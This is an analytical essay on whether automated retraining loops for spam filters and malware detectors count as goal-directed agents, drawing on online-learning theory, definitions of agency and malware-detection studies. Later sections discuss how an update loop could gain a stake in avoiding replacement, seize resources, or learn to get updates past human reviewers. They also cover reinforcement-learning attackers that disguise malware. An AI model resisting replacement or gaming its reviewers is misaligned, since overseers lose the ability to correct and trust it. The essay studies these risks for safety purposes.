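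But the best single filter over a whole year may be a poor one if spammers keep changing. A stricter comparison is with the best sequence of filters that switches at most *s* times. There are at most *N*^(*s*+1)*T*^*s* such sequences, and treating each sequence as an option in its own right gives a bound of

√(½ *T* [(*s* + 1) ln *N* + *s* ln *T*]).

For the same ten filters and 10,000 messages, nine switches raise the regret bound from about 1% of messages to about 7%, and a thousand raise it to 76%. Practical versions of the algorithm avoid listing all the sequences. For models with continuous weights, the number of switches is replaced by the total distance *P* that the best weights move, and well-tuned gradient descent on convex losses has regret of order √(*T*(1 + *P*)). Both guarantees weaken the more often the opponent can force a change.

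Farina and Perdomo (2026) connect this theory to retraining in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They consider a defender who keeps every version of the model and picks one at random for each case. If the versions came from a deterministic algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero, the mixture is approximately stable, however the data change in response to the models. This means that, on average, no single model would have done much better on the data that the mixture produced. The hardness result doesn't apply here because it concerns finding one stable model.

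Retraining qualifies if it uses all past data instead of only the latest batch and the loss is strongly convex. In the spam example with a sensitivity of 1.5, averaging over all past data changes the estimates from 10, 5, 12.5, 1.25 to 10, 5, 8.75, 8.125, and the next estimate is about 8.05. The large swings came from discarding old data. But the same averaging would make a filter slow to respond to a really new trick, so a defender can't rely on it alone.

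The guarantee also holds when several learners, such as email providers facing the same spammers, retrain at once. But a stable mixture, like a stable model, can still have a high loss. Farina and Perdomo call for research into when stability and good performance occur together.

### Opponents who remember

Regret compares the learner's loss with what another option would have lost against the same attacks. This comparison is flawed when the opponent reacts to the learner, because the attacks might have been different if the learner had used the other option all along. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) therefore propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had played the other option from the start and the opponent had reacted to that.

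A theorem in online learning shows that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. Suppose a fraud ring watches which of two checks a bank uses on its first day. If the bank uses the check it was more likely to choose, the ring succeeds every day from then on, whatever the bank does. If the bank uses the other check, the ring never comes back. A bank that picks the likelier check with probability *p* has an expected loss of about *pT* over *T* days, while starting with the other check would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero here, because after the first day both checks do equally badly.

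The result applies to autonomous agents as well as to services with an update loop, because an agent also has to make its first move before it knows what the opponent will punish. Extra intelligence doesn't help if the damage is done before there is anything to learn from. No system can be guaranteed to cope with an unrestricted opponent, which weakens the argument that contested tasks require agents because only agents can cope with such opponents.

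However, the theorem does not establish that services and agents perform equally well, because it allows a different opponent for each learner. An agent might still do better than a service against the fraudsters a particular bank faces. A defender of services would have to show by experiment that the agent doesn't.

The prospects are better when the opponent has a limited memory. Suppose its behaviour depends only on the current round and the previous *m* rounds. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and make it hold each choice for a block of rounds before it updates. After the first *m* rounds of a block the opponent has forgotten the earlier choices, so the learner sees what it would have seen if it had always made this one. For *k* options, policy regret is then at most about

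(*m* + 1)(7*k* ln *k*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3).

With two options, a million rounds and *m* = 1, this is about 4% per round, and the learner holds each choice for about 47 rounds. With *m* = 50, the bound exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing. The method works by updating less often, which lets the defender see how the opponent responds once the opponent has adjusted to a choice. This complicates the idea that a defender should always update as fast as possible.

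Predictability is another weakness of update rules. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that copies the calculations of EXP3, a popular relative of Hedge that receives only the loss of the option it picked. The opponent sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will pick it. EXP3 then loses at a constant rate forever, while the average loss of a defender who stuck with any single option would shrink towards zero. A fixed defence can therefore beat an adaptive one if the opponent knows exactly how the adaptive one learns.

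Much of the work on performative prediction leaves out memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, in the basic framework, people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Farina and Perdomo remove this restriction by letting the data depend in any way on the whole history of models. Their guarantee still holds, but it compares the learner with other models on the data that the learner's own history produced. Arora and colleagues criticise this comparison, so the two results don't conflict.

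Hedge's guarantee is also limited by the options on its list. If none of the ten filters can read pictures, someone has to notice this and add an eleventh that can. Dalvi and colleagues expected people to keep doing this work because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. They suggested letting people add new features to the filter in each round of the game.

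## When an update loop counts as an agent

The objection's last premise is that whatever keeps adapting to an opponent is a goal-directed agent. Whether this is true of an update loop depends on what counts as an agent, and three well-known tests disagree about some of the same systems. Four ways of running a spam filter bring out the differences:

- A frozen filter, which nobody updates.
- A filter that engineers retrain every month, choosing the data and the features themselves.
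- A filter that a program retrains automatically, always to minimise the same loss.
- A filter that AI systems maintain by doing the engineers' research for them, which includes deciding what to change.

### Treating a system as if it had beliefs

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires. As Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains, it doesn't matter whether the system really has any. A system qualifies for this stance if treating it as though it had them lets us predict what it will do. Good chess programs qualify, because a player who knows nothing about a program's code can still expect it to take an undefended queen.

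For a while, an observer can predict most of what the frozen filter does with familiar mail by treating it as an agent that wants to stop spam and believes "winner" is a sign of spam. But something that wanted to stop spam and understood what spam was would also block the same offer in milder words, and Josten and Weis's filter often let such messages through. An observer needs to know the filter's weights to predict those misses.

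Dennett's test is so lenient that even a thermostat can pass. We can say that it closed the switch because it felt the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, discusses a "unity condition" that would make the test stricter. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Its desire for food shows what those behaviours have in common, which a purely physiological account is unlikely to do. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing to the explanation.

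By this stricter standard, the automatic loop is like the thermostat, because one procedure (fit the weights to the latest mail) explains every update. The engineers might add a feature one month, write a rule the next and buy new data the month after. These actions have little in common except that they help to stop spam. The same would be true if AI systems did the engineers' research. The engineers' loop and the AI systems' loop therefore both meet the standard, but the engineers' loop is no problem for CAIS, which never denied that people are agents.

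### Calculating the odds

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between the two kinds of explanation into a calculation. They describe a device by how it responds to inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues, with an allowance for mistakes. Let *M_d* be the average probability that the possible devices give to the observed behaviour, and *M_g* the same average for the possible agents. An observer who starts out undecided then has

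*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M_g* / (*M_g* + *M_d*).

In one experiment, a triangle moved around a small grid with four balloons. It could be a device, which chose each move from its last move and the square in front of it, or an agent, which headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were over 900 to one that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. So did one that changed course from one balloon to another, but only because the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal.

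The same formulas apply to a hypothetical update loop that can alter any of eight parts of a spam filter and, in each of ten months, alters the one that best stops that month's spam. If the observer considers four goals equally likely, *M_g* is at least 1/4 × 1/11, where 1/11 is the average of (1 − *ε*)¹⁰ over all error rates *ε* from 0 to 1. If the spammers use a new trick every month, the observer has no earlier response to learn from, so the devices give each choice a probability of 1/8 and *M_d* is 1/8¹⁰. The odds are then at least 24 million to one in favour of an agent. If the same trick came back every month, *M_d* would be 1/19,448 and the odds only about 440 to one. A successful loop therefore looks much more like an agent when its opponent keeps inventing tricks, because habit can't explain its success.

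A frozen system can also do well on this test. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short. Similarly, "it wants to stop spam" is shorter than a list of the filter's weights. But that goal predicts the filter's behaviour less and less well as reworded spam gets through, so an unchanged filter could go from counting as an agent to counting as a device within days.

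Whether the automatic loop counts as an agent depends on what the observer knows. Someone who sees only its updates may find that a goal explains them best, while someone who has read its short training program has an equally simple mechanical explanation. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case for the same reason. They also note that if the observer counts every possible program as a device, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length to the description, the length of an interpreter for agents. The probability that a system is an agent therefore depends partly on the observer's starting assumptions.

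### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. They note that a test based only on actual behaviour can go wrong when the behaviour is right by accident. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe looks as if it were trying to stop the water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

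The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It goes left or right, but ice makes it slip the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The test has four steps.

1. List the variables. Here they are the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X* and whether it gets the cheese, *U*. The choice affects the position, and the position affects whether it gets the cheese.
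2. Identify the mechanism behind each variable. For *D* this is the mouse's decision rule, for *X* the chance of slipping, and for *U* the probability that the cheese is on the right.
3. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, give the system a chance to learn about the change, and see whether its decision rule responds. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the probability of cheese on the right drops to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this goes left.
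4. Cut the links between variables to find out what the response is for. If position no longer affects the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to the cheese's location too, so it had been responding because of what its choice could bring about.

A variable whose mechanism responds in this way is a decision, and whatever it responds to for its own sake is a utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, including that every agent always chooses its best option.

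If a fault in the mail system swaps the folders, so that messages marked as junk reach the inbox and messages marked as wanted don't, the frozen filter keeps marking messages as before and fails the test. Kenton and colleagues say a thermostat also fails if its heater starts to cool the room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when considered together. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A policy that no longer learns will generally not adapt when its actions begin to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different policy.

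The word "generally" matters here because a model's behaviour can adapt while its weights stay the same. A language model with fixed weights might reverse its answers after reading a note that someone has swapped the folders, and such a model would pass by itself.

The engineers' loop also passes, because the engineers would hear complaints and fix the problem. For the automatic loop, the result depends on what the loss measures. If the loss compares the filter's marks with people's labels for the messages, swapping the folders doesn't affect it, so the loop changes nothing. If the loss counts complaints about the inbox, the loop can learn to reverse the filter's marks. Both versions of the automatic loop adapt when spammers change their wording, so both are agents with respect to their loss. But only the version that learns from complaints selects filters for their effect on people's inboxes,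 so only that version is a goal-directed agent in the objection's sense.

It isn't always obvious which effects an update loop responds to. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to train a recommender system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers build that model from past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions will change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The system may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. An update loop that learns from users' reports could have a similar hidden connection. Researchers have run experiments on learners that shift their own inputs.

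| System | Intentional stance | Probability of being an agent | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen filter | Passes while spam looks familiar | High at first, then falls | Fails |
| Engineers retrain monthly | Passes, because of the people | High | Passes if it includes the engineers |
| Automatic, fixed loss | Passes, but so does a thermostat | Depends on what the observer knows | Passes with respect to its loss |
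| AI systems choose the changes | Passes | High | Passes |

Neither research group tested a spam filter, so these entries are inferences from the definitions. The result of the causal test also depends on which variables the modeller includes, because the method attributes an omitted decision to whatever that decision directly affects. A modeller who leaves out the engineers could therefore conclude that the filter chose its own update.

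The causal test has particular trouble when people and machines share a goal. Kenton and colleagues applied it to a model of a robot helping a human with a shared goal, and it wrongly assigned all their decisions to a single agent. Engineers and AI systems that work on the same filter are in much the same position. The test can show that their combined loop is an agent, but it may not show how much the AI directs that loop, which is what people worried about control most need to know.

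### Adapting without a plan

A system can pass the causal test without planning anything. In the 1940s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate what he called ultrastability. An ultrastable system has essential variables that must stay within limits, as an animal's body temperature must. An inner loop handles ordinary disturbances. If an essential variable goes outside its limits, an outer loop resets the inner loop's connections at random. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine comes to rest only when it reaches a behaviour that keeps the variable within its limits.

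In a lecture on Ashby's theory, Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes frequent small disturbances to a system's main variables from occasional step changes in its parameters. A spam filter faces both. The mix of messages varies from day to day, which a fixed filter can handle. Occasionally, spammers find a new trick that requires a different filter.

Suppose an ultrastable thermostat's heater begins to cool the room. The temperature leaves its limits and the outer loop tries random settings until one of them switches the heater off when the room is cold. The machine has adapted to a change in what its actions do, although nothing in it represents the heater or compares plans. A journal's introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* likens these random resets to mutations in evolution, which also produce adaptation without foresight. (The proof by Kenton and colleagues wouldn't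 cover this machine, because it settles for any setting that works and doesn't look for the best one.)

Random search is slow, however. If a share *s* of all settings works, the outer loop needs 1/*s* tries on average. With ten two-position switches that must all be set correctly at once, that is 1,024 tries. If the loop can test each switch separately, it needs two tries per switch, or 20 in all. Dividing a system into services offers this advantage, provided the problems really are separate. A defender in a hurry would also want an outer loop that can predict which changes are likely to work, so that it needs fewer tries.

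### Rewards, preferences and committees

In the debate over Drexler's report, one defender of CAIS argued that a trained policy is usually poorly modelled as having preferences, because it carries out learned behaviour that is hard to update when circumstances change. The training process and the policy together, on this view, are better modelled as having preferences. This argument fits the causal test well. It supports the claim that the deployed filter is not an agent, but it also concedes that there is some reason to call the update loop one.

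Drexler has two arguments that might still keep the loop from counting as an agent. One is that reinforcement-learning systems don't seek rewards. The learning system runs agents in various environments, records the results and produces better controllers. Rewards guide that process, but the learning system doesn't receive them, and running an agent that collects them uses up training resources. Rewards also don't add up to a single measure of value. When DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games, its researchers had to keep rescaling the scores from different games to make them useful for learning.

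All of this can be true of a loop that passes the causal test. A loop passes if it would produce a different filter if filters had different effects, whether or not anything in the loop wants a reward. Drexler also grants that the "levels can be collapsed". His example is a reinforcement-learning system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to lower their price.

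His other argument is that a system of services is not one utility maximiser. A single service can easily meet the usual conditions for rational choice, since even a system that never acts meets them. But there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents, and some services exist to compete with or criticise others. Suppose three services vote on which of three filters to install. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no utility function describes the group's preferences.

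Such a committee could still adapt to every new kind of spam. Drexler's argument therefore shows that a loop can adapt without maximising any utility function, which counters the assumption that the two go together. The argument barely applies to the automatic loop, because its designers judge every candidate filter by a single loss. Drexler also concedes that a combination of services could behave like a unitary agent, and that problematic agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally.

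### What matters for risk

The last premise is thus true of many update loops if "agent" means only what the causal test requires. Kenton and colleagues note that the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "goal-directed" in a much stronger sense, which includes self-awareness, planning and large-scale goals.

A common worry about AI agents is that they will gather resources or avoid being switched off because this helps with almost any goal. Drexler replies that it helps only with goals that concern the future. A program whose only goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing from still existing tomorrow. How far the worry applies to an update loop depends on four of its properties:

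- **Planning horizon:** how far ahead it considers the effects of an update.
- **Breadth of actions:** what it can do besides changing the filter.
- **A model of the world outside the task:** what it knows about people, companies and its own situation.
- **A stake in its own continuation:** whether it would choose a different update if that made people more likely to keep it running.

Experimenters can test whether the loop has a stake with the method Kenton and colleagues use on the mouse. They could switch the loop off whenever it installs a certain type of filter, give it the chance to learn this, and see whether it starts to avoid that type.

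| System | Causal test | Plans beyond the next update | Acts outside the task | Models the wider world | Has a stake in continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen filter | Fails | No | No | No | No |
| Engineers retrain monthly | Passes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic, fixed loss on labelled mail | Passes | No | No | No | No |
| AI systems choose the changes | Passes | Depends on their objective | Depends on their permissions | Very likely | Depends on their objective |

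The automatic loop passes the causal test but has none of the four properties. It minimises a loss on mail that has already arrived, it can only replace the filter's weights, it models only which words go with which labels, and its loss doesn't depend on whether anybody runs it next month. The engineers' loop has all four properties, because engineers plan ahead, can do many other things, know about the world and would like to keep their jobs. Companies have long experience of managing employees with these properties.

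A model of the wider world is probably the least worrying of the four on its own. Drexler's example is machine translation, which improves with knowledge of history, sport or chemistry but still only turns one text into another. A broad model is more dangerous in a loop that can also use it to act over a long period.

Kenton and colleagues find that when people can override an agent's actions, the best decision rule generally depends on how they do so. If an update loop's loss counts only the updates that reviewers approve, the loop may learn what gets past the reviewers as well as what stops spam. This can happen even without a long planning horizon or any actions outside the task.

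### Whether competition adds the missing properties

An objector can accept the table and reply that competition will lead companies to give the automatic loop all four properties. A company whose loop lacks one of them may lose to a company whose loop has it, and will then add it.

Drexler has a general argument against this. Optimising a system for a task removes whatever the task doesn't need, because unneeded abilities use up money and computing power. A race car, for example, isn't built to carry a busload of passengers. Competition should then make services narrower. But this assumes that the task stays the same, and an adaptive opponent can change which abilities it needs. For example, a spam filter has no use for knowledge of banking until spammers begin to imitate banks.

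For that reason, competition will probably give services a broader model of the world, which Drexler expects them to have, and some planning too. Suppose a strict update would save a mail provider 10 units of loss this month but push spammers into a new trick that adds 3 units of loss in each of the following eleven months. A loop that optimizes over one month installs the update, while a loop that optimizes over a year calculates a net loss of 23 units and doesn't. The longer horizon, which is still limited to a year, helps only if the loop can predict how spammers will react, and a provider that updates monthly can observe just twelve reactions a year.

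A service with a limited time horizon may still try to seize resources. Critics of CAIS have asked whether a rational service with a bounded goal would take more resources if it saw a way to do so. One defender answered that it would, and that the hope is to make the time limit so short that no such opportunity exists. The limit therefore needs to be short compared with the time it takes to acquire and use resources, which may shrink as systems become more capable.

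Competition pushes companies less steadily towards allowing broader actions. If fraudsters bribe an employee or move to another platform, a loop that can only change a filter can't stop them, so its owner may want to give it more powers. But those powers bring legal liability and more expensive mistakes. Someone has to grant each permission, so the company can stop adding them at any point, although it may lose customers if its rivals continue.

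The weakest argument is that competition will give an update loop a stake in its own continuation. Resisting replacement wouldn't help a loop catch more spam, and it would make it harder for the owner to install a better one. Drexler expects something resembling self-preservation across the whole economy, because people keep useful software and discard the rest. He calls this a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light, and denies that it amounts to a will. This selection could still favour products that customers find hard to leave, even if no system planned it.

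A company can also unintentionally give a loop a stake in whether it keeps running by scoring it over a longer period. Suppose the owner scores a loop on the total loss from spam over the next year, including any months after it is replaced. If the loop predicts a loss of 10 a month under its own filters and 15 under a rival's, avoiding replacement for the year lowers its predicted total by 60. If the owner instead counts losses only while the loop is running, the loop gets the lowest possible total by shutting down at once. Neither incentive exists if the owner scores it on last month's mail.

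In the first three systems, people have to make these decisions. When AI systems choose what to change, they may propose a longer horizon or wider permissions to catch more spam. The proposal might well work, and a reviewer who looks only at the amount of spam caught would have no reason to reject it.

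## Malware detection from signatures to scheduled retraining

Malware is software designed to do harm, and a malware detector has the narrow job of labeling files malicious or harmless. Antivirus companies ran update loops long before anyone studied them as such, so malware detection has one of the longest records of a bounded service facing people who keep trying to defeat it. Over four decades, developers have changed what detectors look for. Most of these changes let one update cover more of what attackers might try next, but they often caused more false alarms.

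### From bytes to behaviour

Early scanners searched files for signatures. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts collect known malware, find a short sequence of bytes unique to each sample, and block any file that contains it. A signature catches copies of the same program and rarely causes a false alarm unless the analyst has picked bytes that harmless programs share. But analysts have to write signatures by hand, and signatures seldom catch new malware.

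Around 1990, virus writers began to produce code that changes its own appearance. A polymorphic virus encrypts its body with a different key in each copy and varies the short routine that decrypts it. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body as different instructions with the same effect. Analysts could no longer count on finding a byte sequence common to every copy.

One answer to encrypted viruses was emulation, in which the scanner runs a file briefly in a simulated computer, lets it decrypt itself, and searches the simulated memory for the old signature. This lets one signature match all the encrypted forms of a virus, and it adds few false alarms because the final test is still an exact match. But emulation takes time, and it misses a program that stays encrypted during the short test.

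Heuristics add up points for suspicious traits, such as code that writes to other program files. They can catch a virus nobody has seen before, but they raise more false alarms than signatures do because installers and disk utilities share some of these traits. Machine-learning classifiers work in much the same way, except that training determines how many points each trait gets. Most of them read static features, which software can extract without running the file: its size, the functions it imports, how random its bytes look. Attackers can change many of these features without changing what the malware does, and sometimes do so by accident in a routine revision.

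Behavioural detection looks at what a program does when it runs, such as which files it deletes and which settings it changes. It works across programs that share a technique but no code, and it is harder to evade because malware still has to carry out its harmful actions. But harmless programs also behave in unusual ways. Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, 1,000 behaviour reports to judge, half of them from harmless files. It caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. One of the harmless files it flagged was a properly signed program that changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule against that behaviour would have flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs.

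Watching a file's behaviour is also slow. A sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspect files, can take five minutes or more per file, and Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025. Running each of them for five minutes would keep about 15,600 sandboxes busy around the clock, so a vendor has to use faster methods for the easy cases.

Vendors have since moved much of the work to their own servers. When a scanner finds an unfamiliar file, it can send the file or its fingerprint to the vendor, whose servers compare it with reports from other customers and report whether it appears malicious. This is the centralised learning that Drexler describes for cars. It also cuts the defender's repair time from weeks, when vendors posted floppy disks, to minutes in good cases. A faulty update spreads just as fast, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

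### What Cohen proved

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no virus detector can be perfect. His *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Suppose *D* is a program that always finishes and correctly tells, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. A virus writer could then write a program *C* that works as follows:

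1. Run *D* on *C* itself.
2. If the answer is "virus", stop without infecting anything.
3. If the answer is "harmless", infect another program.

If *D* labels *C* a virus, *C* never infects anything and so isn't one. If *D* labels it harmless, *C* spreads. *D* is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. Virus detection is therefore undecidable, meaning that no program can give the correct answer in every case.

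Cohen ruled out only a detector that is right about every possible program. He did not establish how often a good detector errs on the programs people actually run, or prove that a defender must miss viruses. A company that blocks everything outside an approved list can stop every unapproved virus, but it will also raise many false alarms.

*C* also defeats only *D*. Another detector can classify *C* correctly, although a virus writer can then write a new program to defeat that detector. Real malware authors do something similar. According to research that Saul and colleagues cite, they often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus products on a file, and revise their code until no product flags it. Cohen's proof doesn't estimate how long each revision takes or how much damage the revised program does before the next update.

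The proof also applies to autonomous agents, because *D* can be any computer program, including one that learns, plans and pursues goals. A *C* would therefore also exist for an AI agent that guards a network, so the proof is no evidence that such an agent would do better than an updated service.

### Testing in the order of time

Experiments can measure how fast detectors lose accuracy and how far updates restore it. Many early experiments made detectors look better than they were because researchers mixed files from several years, trained a classifier on a random part and tested it on the rest. A classifier might then be tested on a virus from March after training on its successor from April, which no deployed detector could have seen when the March virus appeared.

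*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) set out rules to prevent this, and later studies have adopted them. Training files must be older than test files, and the test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which *REPLICANT* puts at about 10% for Android apps. Experimenters should also report how performance changes over time.

The share matters because of false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and flags 1% of harmless files. In a test on 10,000 files of which half are malware, it flags 4,750 malicious files and 50 harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 files are malware, it flags 95 malicious files and 99 harmless ones, and more than half its alarms are false. Researchers therefore often report the *F*₁ score, which combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of malware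 caught):

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

In the first test *F*₁ is 0.97, and in the second it is 0.65, although the detector is the same.

Malware detectors score considerably lower when they are tested on data from after their training period. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) cites one study in which detection performance was up to 50% worse on later data than in a random split, and another in which a detector's performance fell from 99% to 76% within six months of deployment. It also cites evidence that some malware families, which are groups of related programs, hardly drift. The objection is therefore right that an unchanged detector usually gets worse, but the speed varies a great deal.

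### Retraining on schedule or on demand

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 experiments to compare three policies: never retrain, retrain on every new batch of data, or retrain only when a statistical test indicates that the data have changed. The researchers used 23,190 samples of Android malware from five families, dated 2005 to 2020. They sorted each family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50, with 30 samples for training and 20 for testing. In each experiment, a classifier had to tell one family from another.

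Without retraining, the best of four types of classifier averaged 84.2% accuracy. With constant retraining, even the worst averaged 93.3%, and the best, a small neural network, reached 96.7%. The same network scored 82.5% without retraining and 94.8% when retrained only after one of the drift tests detected a change. Using that test kept about 87% of the benefit of constant retraining while avoiding more than 58% of the retrainings. A different test, which counts how many new samples look like outliers, generally did better.

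These results overstate the benefit of retraining. The researchers had too few samples for a separate tuning set, so they tuned the classifiers on the test samples and describe the result as an "oracle-style upper bound". Each newly trained classifier was also tested on samples from the same batch it had trained on, as if the defender needed no time to collect labels and deploy the update. The classifier that never retrained was tested on samples up to thirteen years newer than its training data.

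The task was also easier than an antivirus company's. It included no harmless files, so there could be no false alarms on them, and each batch contained a single malware family, so someone had to identify the family before running the drift test. The experiments make it plausible that defenders can skip many scheduled updates when drift is uneven, but they don't show that skipping them is safe against an opponent who knows the drift test and changes their malware slowly enough to avoid triggering it.

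Guldemir and colleagues point out that very frequent retraining may have too little new data to learn from, while infrequent retraining misses important changes. Their system, FARM, adds a new malware family as soon as it has a few labelled examples, and retrains fully once enough have accumulated. On families absent from its training data, it had an average *F*₁ of 0.85 after the initial update and 0.94 after full retraining.

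### The price of a label

Retraining requires correctly labeled programs. To label a new program, an expert has to analyze it by hand or somebody has to run it at length in a sandbox, and Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) note in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* that neither method scales. Labels can also be unreliable. *REPLICANT* counts an app as malware if at least two products on VirusTotal flag it. With a stricter threshold of four, which leaves out more borderline cases, the detectors' error rate on malware from 2022 fell from 63.8% to 46.9%. Much of the measured decline may therefore depend on how malware is defined.

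Active learning reduces the number of files that experts must label. The current model scores all the new files, experts label only the most informative ones, and the model retrains with those labels. Experts usually label the files whose scores are closest to the dividing line between malware and harmless files. If a detector gives four files probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.55 and 0.02 of being malware, the expert examines the one at 0.55.

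In *REPLICANT*'s experiments, experts could label 400 files a month, or about one in twelve. Li and colleagues allowed 500 and picked the files at random. They found that with fewer labels the detector became unusable at low false-alarm rates. Saul and colleagues cite a study in which random selection worked about as well as more complex methods. Random selection also gives experts a chance of seeing well-disguised malware, which may score 0.02 and would never reach an expert who examines only files the detector is unsure about.

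Saul and colleagues tried to do without the monthly labels by using behaviour, which changes more slowly than code. They had Gemini write detection rules from the behaviour reports of 4,307 Windows malware samples that had appeared by September 2019. Of the 13,998 rules it produced, the researchers kept the 8,648 that passed a set of checks, including one that a rule flagged none of the 7,006 harmless files from the same period. Their system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, a static classifier and Gemini's own reading of the file's behaviour report. They then ran it without updates on files from the next twelve months.

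| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules alone, never updated | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Static classifier, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident, never updated | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The static classifier's *F*₁ fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, a decline that the averages do not show, while Trident's was 0.975 at both the start and the end. A service that nobody updated therefore did at least as well as one with a monthly update loop, which is evidence against the premise that a fixed service must become outdated within months. Writing the rules was also a bounded task of the kind Drexler has in mind. Gemini received a report and returned text, and people chose the tests that determined which rules were used.

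There are two reasons for caution. Some malware detects that it is in a sandbox, or crashes there, and leaves an almost empty report. The rules missed most of these samples. The experiment also breaks the rule about time order, because Gemini's training data run to January 2025 and it may have known things about the malware of 2020 that nobody could have known in September 2019. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with malware from 2026, and the new rules caught 93.9% of it, which makes it unlikely that Gemini had simply memorised the samples. But the rules and the test samples both came from 2026, so the repeat did not test whether the rules would still work a year later.

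### Retraining under attack

The drift in these experiments came from old collections of malware, whose authors were not responding to the classifiers under test. *REPLICANT* adds an attacker, a program trained by reinforcement learning to disguise Android malware without changing what the malware does. The study used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 and seven types of detector.

The researchers also used the attacker to harden the detectors, a method known as adversarial training. They ran it against a detector, added the successful disguises to the training data with the label "malware", retrained, and repeated this for 15 rounds. If Δ(*x*) is the set of disguises available for a sample *x* with label *y*, and *L* measures the error of a detector *f*, the aim is to choose the *f* that minimises the average over all samples of

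max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*), where *x′* ranges over Δ(*x*).

The detector trains on the most effective disguise the attacker can find for each sample. This makes red-teaming a routine step in the update loop. The table compares five ways of maintaining a detector over three years, with *F*₁ on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Maintenance | Average *F*₁ | Attack success with full access to the original detector | Attack success without it |
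|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening once, then monthly retraining with new disguised samples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary monthly retraining nearly doubled the average score, but the score stayed well below the 80.4 that the detectors averaged in their first month. Retraining barely hindered the attacker, because the newly labelled files included none of the attacker's disguises, and it even undid part of the earlier hardening. Only the combined method did well on both measures, which suggests running the attack on each month's new malware samples in the laboratory before retraining on them.

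The 0.6% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the attacker learned from the original detector and then never changed, while the defender updated every month. Real opponents would probe the new versions as well.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests what a more inventive opponent might achieve. The researchers hardened detectors against half of the modifications in their collection. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time because it could use disguises outside Δ(*x*), the set that hardening protects against.

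The red team's search method also affects how well the detectors learn. Detectors trained against *REPLICANT*'s varied attacks let 9.9% of them through, while those trained against an older, more repetitive attack program let through 62.4%. But with constant effort, the varied search had almost stopped finding new disguises after five rounds, so the researchers doubled the effort every five rounds.

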